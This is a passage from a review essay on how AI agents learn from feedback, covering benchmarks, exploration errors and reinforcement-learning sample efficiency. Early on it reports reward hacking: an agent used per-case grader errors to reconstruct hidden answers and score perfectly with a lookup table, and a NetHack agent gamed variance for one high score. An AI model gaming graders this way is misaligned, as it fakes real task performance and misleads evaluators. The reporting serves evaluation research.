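Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent identified from the separate scores that the motion of the black holes was now the main weakness. It stopped revising the whole analysis and adjusted the masses it had assumed for the black holes. Over 17 submissions, the score for that part rose from 64 to 89, and the total score rose to 59.7.

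The agent spent most of the remaining time on the Hanford waveform. It raised its score on that part from 47 to 95 by shifting the waveform in time and fitting the remaining errors. A small correction to the Livingston waveform then raised the total score from 66.9 to 67.0. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

The agent clearly used the feedback to decide what to work on, but it may not have got much better at analysing gravitational waves. The same wave passed through both detectors, so a better general method should have helped with both. However, the Livingston waveform finished at 57 and both frequency charts were below 45. Some of the late improvement probably came from fitting one particular target more closely.

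While developing the tasks, ByteDance caught agents taking this much further. In a task to predict fluid flow past a cylinder, the grader reported the error on each case. One agent used these errors as equations to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best physics-based submission scored 0.165. In NetHack, an agent found that playing more randomly improved its chance of one exceptional game. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks, but a rising score on the remaining ones could still partly reflect learning about the grader.

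### Choosing the next experiment

In a laboratory, each attempt can take days, so the number of attempts may matter more than the time spent thinking between them. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 55 tasks in which a model proposes up to 30 experiments, one after another. Each proposed experiment counts as one sample.

Pareto, the company behind the test, reports in its post *Introducing LEAPBench* that 45 of the tasks come from biology and ten from education. The biology tasks include choosing the conditions for growing cells. For each task, the researchers fitted a statistical model to published results. This model returns a single number for each proposed experiment, so no one performs the experiments.

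Zhang and colleagues score models on both the final result and the area under the curve of the best result so far. Suppose two models start at 50 and reach 90, one on its seventh experiment and the other on its fifteenth. Their final results are the same, but their average best-so-far scores over 30 experiments are 82 and 71.

On 25 of the 55 tasks, the model with the largest area didn't have the best final result. Pareto reports that on many such tasks the two winners finished within 1% of each other, but the winner by area got there after a median of seven experiments, compared with 15 for the other. Some difference is inevitable, since a large area comes largely from reaching good results early, but eight more experiments could take months in a real laboratory.

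The researchers also compared the models with GP-UCB, a standard optimisation method that knows nothing about biology. It fits a smooth surface to the results so far, together with an estimate of its own uncertainty at each point, and then tries

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_x\,[\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)]$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted result, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much the method favours unexplored options. When the language models were also given only unlabelled variables, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GP-UCB on 64% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 8B on 11%. No model was reliably better than GP-UCB across the whole set. The models may have a small advantage that 55 tasks are too few to detect, and they are not the newest models, but general knowledge and long reasoning helped them little.

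Telling the models what the variables meant improved their results in education, but in biology it more often worsened than improved them. This was clearest in six biology tasks where the most common choice in the literature wasn't the best one. The models kept proposing the common choice even when the feedback favoured another. Prior knowledge can therefore slow learning as well as speed it up. However, the correct answers in these tasks come from a statistical model fitted to about 60 data points on average, so a language model that followed the literature might have been right about the cells even when its answer was marked wrong.

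Pareto also reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to maximise the area score improved its learning efficiency on 14 of 21 new tasks. This is suggestive, but if training had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more would improve about 9% of the time.

*SciDesignBench* (2026), which covers 520 design tasks in 14 scientific fields, also found that the models that produced the best designs from scratch weren't necessarily the best at improving a design with feedback from a simulator.

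### A one-sentence shortcut

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, has a partial answer to the problem of exploiting the grader. Its 29 tasks ask agents to improve a machine-learning system over 24 hours. After each submission the agent sees a score on one set of data, while its official score comes from another set that it never sees. The measure is again an area under a curve, this time of the hidden score:

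$$\text{AUARC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

where $r_i$ is the hidden score of the agent's current best submission, $\Delta t_i$ is how long it remained the best, and $T$ is the length of the run.

GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. Astra's early lead counts for a lot in AUARC, which averages over time, so Fable 5.1 moved ahead on that measure only by hour 22. A test that stopped after ten hours would have ranked Astra above Fable 5.1. Models that submitted more often didn't score higher overall (the correlation was −0.26).

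Bespoke Labs then condensed what agents had discovered in these long runs into a single sentence and gave it to a model starting afresh, with a limit of 200 turns. On 22 of the tasks, the average hidden scores were:

| Run | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 turns, no hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| 200 turns with the hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Full long run | 0.592 | 0.449 |

The hint gave Opus 5 about 70% of the benefit of the long run, and Muse Spark nearly all of it. This helps with the carpenter problem, because the new run started with the hint but none of the unfinished work. It suggests that much of what agents gain over a long run of this kind is knowledge that can be stated in a sentence. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, a whole strategy guide helped the models only modestly. Perhaps advice about which method to use is easier to follow than advice about playing a hand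 of cards.

### Where agents and people cross

None of these results shows how agents compare with people who spend the same amount on a problem. As part of its taxonomy, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

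To estimate the human rate, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other records, then settled on roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six models then started from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to about $10,000 each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest. After spending $3,300, it had found an improvement of about 1.3%, which would have cost the same amount in human labour. After $10,000 it had reached about 1.5%, while people working at the estimated rate would have reached 4% for the same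 money.

The exact figures depend heavily on the human rate:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The crossing is better supported than any of these numbers. METR also sees it in two earlier tests, RE-Bench and PaperBench. *EdgeBench* cites a programming contest in which agents levelled off while strong human players kept improving.

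### Why do the agents flatten out?

A natural interpretation is that people keep learning over a long project and agents don't. The contributors' accounts partly support this. Both felt that finding an improvement took about as long as ever, because their skills and tools got better while the remaining ideas got harder to find. If so, the contributors learned a good deal even though they found improvements at a steady rate, and an agent that didn't learn in this way would slow down, as METR observed.

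In METR's own explanation, the agents are like apple pickers who quickly pick the apples within reach but can't get the higher ones, however long they continue. The maintainer of the contest described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and METR found that people's contributions more often involved changes to the design that would also help other models. If this explanation is right, the agents lack certain kinds of ideas, which may have nothing to do with how well they learn from experience. It would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't give twice the improvement, since the second run would mostly find the same changes.

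The human line also combines the successes of many contributors over more than a year, while each agent worked alone for days. It represents people who already knew the contest well. One contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how everything worked. At METR's wage that would cost $10,500, more than an agent's whole budget, so a newcomer would stay behind the agents for much longer than the human line does. Agents had also set some of the records before the starting point, which may have left fewer easy improvements for METR's agents to find.

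Newer models seem to level off much later. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on another version of the contest, scored by training steps instead of time. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 had closed 41% of that gap after one day and 82% after almost nine. Opus 4.8, the strongest model METR tested, closed 39% in three days.

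These results are the best of several runs per model, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in them, only ideas similar to published ones. The agents had no internet access, but they could have remembered the ideas from training. METR had to discard some of its early runs because the models knew about later records. Still, Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day, which suggests it hadn't quickly found every improvement it could. Without a comparison of costs, though, this doesn't show whether the point where people overtake agents has moved.

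### Exact answers and noisy ones

A proof checker usually accepts or rejects a step within seconds. Training a language model twice with the same settings, by contrast, gives slightly different results. If chance moves each result by about 1%, and an agent tries 100 useless changes once each, the best one will look about 2.5% better than the original. Confirming a real improvement of 0.5% would take around 32 runs of each version.

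GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made this mistake in METR's experiment. Stronger models handle noise better. In 62 of about 100 of Prime Intellect's runs, the agent measured the noise for itself instead of trusting the figure in its instructions, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. But the problem remains, and *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026) concludes that agents misallocate their measurements when results are noisy.

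Exact feedback doesn't guarantee progress either. In *EdgeBench*'s formal mathematics tasks, where feedback is about as exact as it can be, Opus 4.8 scored 55.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 14.1. In professional knowledge work, where the feedback is mostly critique, they scored 47.0 and 37.0. Exact feedback may help strong models far more than weak ones, or the two models may just have differed more in mathematics to begin with. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) gave models scores, measurements and logs after each engineering design. OpenAI's o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks after ten rounds, but models still failed at designing analogue chips after all ten.

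There is much less evidence about slow feedback. An agent in EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task could submit again after two minutes, and LEAPBench uses statistical models in place of experiments that might take weeks. If growing a batch of cells takes ten days, 30 experiments in a row would take most of a year. LEAPBench can estimate how many experiments an agent would need, but not whether the agent would still use the first result well by the time it got the last one.

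## What makes one model learn from fewer tries than another?

Suppose a model restarts a router and the office network stays down. To learn from this failure, the model must have chosen an action whose result was informative. It must then interpret the result, store the lesson, recall it when it is relevant, and act on it. A mistake at any step can waste the attempt, so two models that need the same number of attempts may be slow to learn for different reasons.

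### Choosing an informative action

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) had agents use a simulated robot arm to build 51 structures out of cubes. One is a T, with two cubes side by side on top of a single cube. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each top cube is directly above the edge of the bottom one, 2 cm from its middle, and the first top cube placed slides off. If the robot turns the bottom cube by 45 degrees, its corners reach $2\sqrt{2}\approx 2.8$ cm from the middle, and both top cubes stay up.

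An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts at the T and could read its own notes from earlier attempts. In the first attempt, it put the same cube in the same place three times, and the cube fell each time. By the third attempt, it had settled for holding one of the top cubes in the gripper, which gets two of the three cubes right. It wrote in its notes that "angling" was a possible but unlikely solution, and it didn't test the idea, though turning a cube once would have been enough to do so.

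Agents that kept notes solved more than 90% of the easy structures, so they were able to operate the robot. Agents based on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always failed on the 27 hard structures, and the best agent solved two. Ghugare and colleagues think exploration is the main bottleneck. But each agent had at most three attempts, and the researchers ran each one only once. Opus 4.6 also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, where newer models came close to 100% within months, so current models may do much better on the hard structures too.

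Models often stop exploring too early. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that search widely and then concentrate on the best area beat language models on every task, whatever the number of tries allowed. When the task was to find the highest point in a landscape, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often used most of its tries around the first peak it found. Models also tried few of the possible decks in the card game Earthborne Rangers.

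A model may need more tries if it has trouble coming up with new candidates to test, which seems to have happened in *Explore or Confirm?*. In the paper's simulated laboratory, where results are noisy, three of five models spent most of their measurements re-testing candidates. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, and on real protein data it helped two of the models make much better final choices.

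Differences between models grow as exploration gets harder. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web agents on pages with more and more distracting items. Claude's and OpenAI's agents kept about 90% of their initial success at finding the right item, while the other four kept 51% to 74%.

### Counting exploration and exploitation errors

Exploration means looking for new information, and exploitation means using information you already have. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out how to count errors of both kinds from an agent's moves alone.

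The agent walks around a grid and sees only which directions are open. Some cells contain tasks, many of which it can do only after completing others. It discovers these dependencies by finding the tasks, which have random names such as D7UX so that it can't guess the order. To succeed, it has to complete a final task before it runs out of moves.

For every move, the researchers work out where an agent could usefully be heading:

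| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule misses an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, because every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

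$$S=c+e+n$$

Here $c$ is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, $e$ is the number of crossings of the same passage beyond the second, and $n$ is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several useful destinations, any move that raises $S$ without making progress is an error. For example, an agent might step up from a cell, return, step down and return again. The last step is its third visit to that cell, so it counts as an error.

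Each error score is the total divided by the number of moves on which that kind of action was appropriate. An exploration error of 0.3 means the agent wasted 30% of the moves it could have used to explore.

Across 13 models, exploration error was very strongly related to success, with an $R^2$ of 0.947, while the $R^2$ for exploitation error was 0.006. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in success that a straight line accounts for, here with the errors on a logarithmic scale.

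### Why the correlation doesn't prove cause

Both numbers come from the same runs, and a stuck agent often wanders until it runs out of moves, so failure can increase the exploration error as well as result from it. A third factor could also affect both. A model that keeps good track of where it has been will probably explore better and also be better at remembering which tasks depend on which.

Exploitation may still matter despite its tiny $R^2$, because a model that finds hardly any tasks has few chances to misuse what it knows, and so can fail with a low exploitation error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates depend on the path each agent takes, and recommend using them alongside success rates. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead compares an agent's reward with the most it could have earned from what it had discovered.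 If an agent finds 60 of 100 coins and collects 45, it loses 40 coins through poor exploration and 15 through poor exploitation.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of cause. Park and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4.1's instructions telling it to prioritise exploration. Of the four versions they tried, this one produced the fewest exploration errors and the most successes. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) had various models explore an environment without knowing the task, then gave their findings to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the task. Only the explorer changed, so differences in success should come from the exploration. Qwen3-4B could do worse with findings from poor exploration than with none.

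So exploration probably affects success, but a grid where agents must find everything by walking around exaggerates its importance. *Aegis* (2025) classified the failures of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on more practical work, such as managing files and retrieving medical records. It attributed between 27% and 30% of these failures to exploration.

### Working out what a result means

A model can get an informative result and misread it. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe Opus 4.6 trying to place four cubes in a diamond. The cubes overlap unless the robot turns them first. After two failed attempts, the agent wrote in its notes that the gripper was to blame because it missed by about 2 cm when holding a cube in a certain way, but the agent never checked this.

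In another task, the robot had to hold two cubes in mid-air, one above the other. The agent suggested in its notes that an invisible base might support them, although a cube had already fallen to the ground at that spot. The solution was to pick up both cubes together.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested whether models could use past results to choose the best option. All of the models, which are now old, did worse than fitting a straight line to the data (linear regression), even when the true relationship wasn't a straight line. The models were more useful for suggesting what to try when the options had meaningful descriptions.

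Meaningful task names helped one model but not the other in Park and colleagues' experiment. When they named the tasks after steps in cooking pasta instead of using random codes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. Gemini made fewer exploitation errors but more exploration errors, possibly because it relied too much on prior knowledge. Each condition had only 20 runs, so GPT-4.1's improvement was from three successes to nine.

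### Storing the lesson and finding it again

Opus 4.6's notes on a leaning staircase listed five lessons, but Ghugare and colleagues considered three of them much less important than the others. They thought the notes looked comprehensive but weren't much use for the next attempt. Notes can also preserve a mistake. After the T-shaped structure, the agent recorded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve, which would discourage it from looking for the solution in a later attempt.

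Even a complete record doesn't help if the model can't find the relevant part. Park and colleagues wrote a simple program that summarised each agent's history before every move. It listed the cells the agent had visited, the unvisited cells it could reach and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have worked all of this out from what it had already seen, but the summaries made a large difference:

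| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

The gains are 29.6 and 37.0 percentage points, or eight and ten more successes in 27 runs. These models evidently had information they weren't using. Retrieving it may not have been their only difficulty. The program also worked out which tasks were ready, so some of the gain could come from saving the models that reasoning.

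### Productive and wasted steps in coding

In *IDE-Bench*, Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents spend their steps when they write software. They gave 15 models five independent attempts at each of 80 tasks, using code that had never been public. Each attempt could have up to 100 steps, where a step is one round of reasoning and tool use. The researchers call a step productive if at least one edit goes through, exploration if the agent doesn't try to edit, and non-productive if every edit fails, for example because of a syntax error.

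| Model | Solved on first attempt | Steps per attempt | Productive | Exploration | Non-productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 33.5 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 38.8 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.8% | 65.5 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.0% | 16.3 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 8.9% |
| Command R+ | 0.0% | 36.1 | 2.7% | 79.3% | 18.0% |

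The strongest models spend very few steps on failed edits, but their shares of productive and exploratory steps are harder to interpret. Grok has the highest share of productive steps but solved only 35% of the tasks on its first attempt, because an edit can go through and still be wrong. Opus 4.5's figures imply about 0.6 productive steps per attempt, which is hard to reconcile with solving 84% of the tasks. It probably changed many files with terminal commands, which would count as exploration.

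Mateega and colleagues also found that in 63.0% of failed attempts, the agent had read fewer than three files before its first edit. This is consistent with agents acting before they have enough information, but weaker models tend to edit early and also fail for other reasons, so reading more might not have helped. Agents also rarely checked their work immediately. Only 8.0% of edits were followed directly by a terminal command, such as one that runs the tests.

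The agent read the same file more than five times in 27.6% of failed attempts overall, and in 74.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers treat this rereading as a sign that the agent had lost track of what it knew, but some of it was probably sensible, since a file changes when an agent edits it.

### Acting on the lesson

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) created series of ten games that share a hidden pattern, so a model can use what it learns in one game to do better in the next. In one series, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But the answer is always one of the same three numbers, and a player who knows them needs at most two guesses, because if the middle number is wrong, the reply shows which of the other two is right.

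Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often went back to halving the full range in every game. That is reasonable if there is no sign of a pattern, but less so in another series, where the instructions hinted at one. Before the tenth game, Gemini wrote that all nine previous answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but it then guessed 5,365 and kept halving the full range.

Models sometimes did worse when the instructions described the pattern in full. In a game where the player turns one word into another through a chain of allowed words, they proposed words that weren't allowed, apparently because they gave too much weight to following the pattern. A model therefore has to work out how far to rely on a pattern, as well as what the pattern is.

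To separate gathering information from using it, Mittal and colleagues let one model play the first few games and another take over with the full record. If $R(X\to Y)$ is the reward that model $Y$ earns after taking over from model $X$, then the advantages of model $B$ over model $A$ are

$$\text{exploration gain}=R(B\to C)-R(A\to C)$$

$$\text{exploitation gain}=R(C\to B)-R(C\to A)$$

where $C$ is whichever model they keep the same. This is a cleaner comparison than a correlation across models, because both players in each comparison either inherit the same record or hand over to the same model.

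### Training models to learn across tasks

Mittal and colleagues used this method to find out what training changes. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning either on single games or on whole series of ten, where the reward was the total over the series. These are the results for number guessing:

| Training | Total reward over ten games | Change from first game to last |
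|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23 | −18% |
| Single games | 3.36 | −11% |
| Whole series | 5.78 | +75% |

Training on single games made the model better at guessing numbers, but only training on whole series made it improve as a series went on. When the researchers swapped players partway through, the model trained on whole series had an advantage over the one trained on single games of 13% to 30% in exploitation and 1% to 17% in exploration.

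This is nearly the opposite of what Park and colleagues' correlations suggest, probably because the tasks differ. Any agent that finishes a number-guessing game learns the answer, so exploring better helps little. On a grid, an agent that explores badly may never find the tasks it needs. The balance also varied among Mittal and colleagues' other games.

Some of the improvement carried over to new games. Models trained on three kinds of game earned an average of 14% more than the untrained model on a fourth kind. They may partly have become better players in general, since the reward in number guessing still fell by 9% over the series.

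The usual kind of training may even make a model a worse learner. "Look Before You Leap" reports that reinforcement learning focused on completing tasks can weaken exploration. This makes sense if the training rewards only the current task, because an action then gets no reward for producing information that is useful in the next task.

### Did the model learn, or did the system?

GPT-4.1 finished more maps when Park and colleagues' program summarised the history, but the model's weights hadn't changed and it hadn't written the summaries. The program stored the observations and worked out which tasks were ready, while the model chose the moves. It seems most accurate to say that the whole system learned the map and the model did part of the work. A model that writes its own notes in Earthborne Rangers does more of the work, because it also has to decide what is worth remembering. We can reasonably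 say that this model learned, although it loses what it learned if someone deletes the notes.

Giving the notes to a second model would help to measure how much of the first model's improvement came from them. If the second model improves as much as the first, the notes contain most of what the first one learned. If it improves much less, something else probably helped the first model, such as skill at applying its own advice.

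The main argument for testing the bare model is that otherwise a difference between two models could come from their harnesses. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a leaderboard that avoids this by running every model through the same small software agent. A harness can also contain its designer's understanding of the task. Park and colleagues already knew that unvisited cells and ready tasks would matter, so their program lists them. A model that needs this help may struggle with a task that nobody has analysed in advance.

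A language model can't take actions or keep notes without a harness, so a test of the "bare" model is a test with a very simple harness. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. People also use whole systems, so someone deciding whether to hire an engineer or use an AI system needs to know how well the system works, regardless of which part is responsible.

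If the budget allows, it is usually best to test models both with a common harness and with the best harness available for each. The common harness is better for comparing models, and the best available one is better for estimating what people could achieve with a given model. The distinction between model and harness will get harder to draw as models build more of their own tools. Some agents playing the ARC-AGI-3 games wrote their own simulators, and a tool that a model invents during a task is surely part of what the model can do.

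## Why does training need so many more examples than a person does?

A model that learns in context can read the error message from its last attempt. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, uses a reward instead, and on many training tasks the reward is only a pass or a fail. That result often carries very little information, which is one reason training takes so many attempts.

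### The information in a pass or fail

Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of repairing a faulty network. In information theory, an event with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so rare events carry more than common ones. Heads in a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a one-in-eight event carries three. Since the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and fails with probability $1-p$, the average information in the result of one attempt is

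$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

No training method can get more than this, on average, out of a bare pass or fail.

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.5$, success and failure each carry one bit of information, so the average is 1 bit per attempt. If $p=0.01$, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts on average, and a failure carries 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is then about 0.08 bits per attempt. An agent that doesn't improve in the meantime needs 100 attempts on average for its first success, and 100 results together carry only about 8 bits.

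| Chance of success | Average attempts to first success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 6.64 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.97 |

The last column is for a learner that sees the correct answer, assuming there is only one. Pretraining works like this, because the text always contains the next token. At a 1% chance of success, seeing the answer provides 82 times as much information as a pass or fail. A pass or fail is as uninformative on very easy tasks as on very hard ones, since the average result carries 0.08 bits at both 99% and 1%.

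Many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that went better than the others. On a hard task, all the attempts may fail, which leaves nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 20 attempts will all fail 82% of the time.

Long tasks make this worse because the model does more work for each result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (RL is reinforcement learning) considers tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time. If an attempt takes a million tokens of output, a pass or fail provides less than one bit of information, roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides for the same number of tokens. The million tokens is a guess and o3 is an old model, but agents now work on much longer tasks.

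### A few well-aimed bits

By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should hardly work on language models, but it works well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that it often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in hundreds or thousands of steps, and can bring strong gains in ten. (A step is one update of the weights and normally uses many attempts, so ten steps is a lot more than ten samples.)

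The essay's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining is unrelated to the task. To predict the next word of a forum post about routers, a model has to learn about spelling, style and the writer's opinions as well as routers, whereas a reward depends only on whether the router works. The main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. However, this kind of imitation also discards the failed attempts, which could explain part of the difference.

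*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that the model must already succeed some of the time for reinforcement learning to work. Developers therefore often train it first on material that resembles the target task. The early Atari programs had no such preparation and had to learn everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen, so they needed an enormous amount of play.

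*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities to a model. Some researchers think it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do with enough tries. If so, an untrained model should catch up with a trained one when both get many attempts. But the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, with three different training algorithms. The untrained models might still catch up with more attempts than the study allowed.

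### More feedback from each attempt

Suppose a repair has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 63% of the time. It completes the whole repair about 1% of the time, so a single pass or fail result at the end provides 0.08 bits of information. If the agent instead learns whether each step worked, and continues after a mistake, each result provides 0.95 bits. The whole attempt then provides 9.5 bits, over 100 times as much information from the same work.

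Gains in practice are smaller. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) added estimated rewards for individual steps to training on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model took 105 updates to reach a level that took about twice as many with ordinary training on final results. Going further and rewarding every token complicates learning in long interactions, according to the paper.

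Written feedback can carry even more information. If a network could have any one of 100 equally likely faults, a message that names the right one carries 6.6 bits. But *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of training methods, notes that writing such feedback takes a capable critic. In the Seq@K experiments, critiques on specialist tasks clearly helped only when the critic knew the grading criteria.

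Several groups at Amazon are working on this problem. *MURPHY* (Soatto, 2026) argues that the usual training method suits agents poorly because it rewards final results on isolated prompts, while agents must revise their work in response to feedback. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026) gives five lessons for helping agents learn more from each training run. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists stable and sample-efficient reinforcement learning as one of the four core problems in training agents to use a computer.

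### Paprika: choosing what to practise

A model learns little from very easy or very hard tasks, so a developer can also save attempts by choosing tasks well. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Paprika, a method that does this while teaching a model to explore. The model was trained on ten kinds of task that require gathering information, such as Twenty Questions, Battleship and a murder mystery.

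Tajwar and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each training task, normally 20 times. They paired its quickest success with a randomly chosen worse attempt and trained the model to prefer the better one. Its average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. They report using about 22,500 attempts, but this counts only the attempts they kept for training. Their task counts imply that the model made about 250,000.

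Some of what the model learned carried over to kinds of task it hadn't trained on. In one task, it had 20 tries to find which of several options gave the highest reward. After training only on the other nine kinds of task, it chose correctly 62.25% of the time, up from 42.25%. A similar test with the code-breaking game Mastermind showed almost no improvement. Training on 100,000 ordinary conversations made the model worse at all ten kinds of task, so practice at conversation alone doesn't explain the gains.

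To decide what to practise next, Paprika estimates a task's learning potential:

$$\nu=\frac{\sigma}{R}$$

where $R$ is the model's average reward on the task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the model always gets the same reward, $\nu$ is zero and there is nothing to learn from comparing its attempts. Testing every task would use up the attempts the method is supposed to save, so Paprika sorts tasks into groups and picks the group with the highest value of

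$$\frac{s_k}{n_k}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j n_j}{n_k}}$$

The first term is the average learning potential measured so far in group $k$, and the second is a bonus for rarely sampled groups, where $n_k$ is the number of times group $k$ has been sampled.

This formula wouldn't suit a reward that records only pass or fail. Learning potential would then equal $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. That is 1 when the chance is 50% and about 10 when it is 1%, so the formula would favour tasks the model almost always fails. Tajwar and colleagues instead based the reward in their experiment on the number of turns the model needed.

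Paprika's method for choosing tasks was tested on Twenty Questions, with topics sorted into easy, medium and hard. After three rounds of 250 tasks, it beat random selection by 1.4 percentage points in average success and 3.3 points in pass@4. These gains are small, and most of Paprika's improvement evidently comes from practising varied tasks rather than from how the tasks are chosen.

### SCOUT: letting small networks explore

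A system called SCOUT uses small neural networks for early exploration. These networks need far less compute than a language model, so they can try huge numbers of moves in an unfamiliar spatial or symbolic task. The language model is first trained to imitate their recorded moves, then trained on its own attempts with reinforcement learning.

With this method, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training took about 60% fewer hours of processor time. The comparison with Gemini shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence about sample efficiency because Gemini presumably hadn't practised these tasks.

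SCOUT mainly reduces the number of attempts that the expensive model has to make. It doesn't necessarily reduce the total number, and may well increase it. That tradeoff is worthwhile in a simulated puzzle, but not in a laboratory, where an experiment costs the same whichever network proposed it.

### Practice that a computer can mark

In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, Schröder (2026) had models practise without tasks or solutions written by people. In the first experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Lua programs and predicted what they would print, and an interpreter ran them. The model then trained on the programs whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once in four tries.

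Over four rounds, average accuracy on a separate exam rose from 5.05% to 13.24% across four independent runs. The first round used about 1,000 programs per run and raised accuracy by 5.07 percentage points. By the fourth round, the number of programs had grown to about 8,000, but the additional 7,000 had added only 3.11 points. The gains in the last two rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

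The second experiment used Vim, a text editor controlled by typed commands. Checking an edited file shows only whether the model passed or failed, whereas a Lua interpreter gives the right answer even if the model didn't find it. The untrained model failed every attempt at the 100 exam tasks, so it would have learned nothing from pass-or-fail practice on tasks that hard. A model about seven times larger wrote easier practice tasks from Vim's manual instead and supplied most of the worked solutions.

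The best results came from writing the instructions last. The larger model chose what the files should look like before and after, found commands that made the change, and described the job only after Vim had confirmed the result. These are the results for 1,200 exam attempts:

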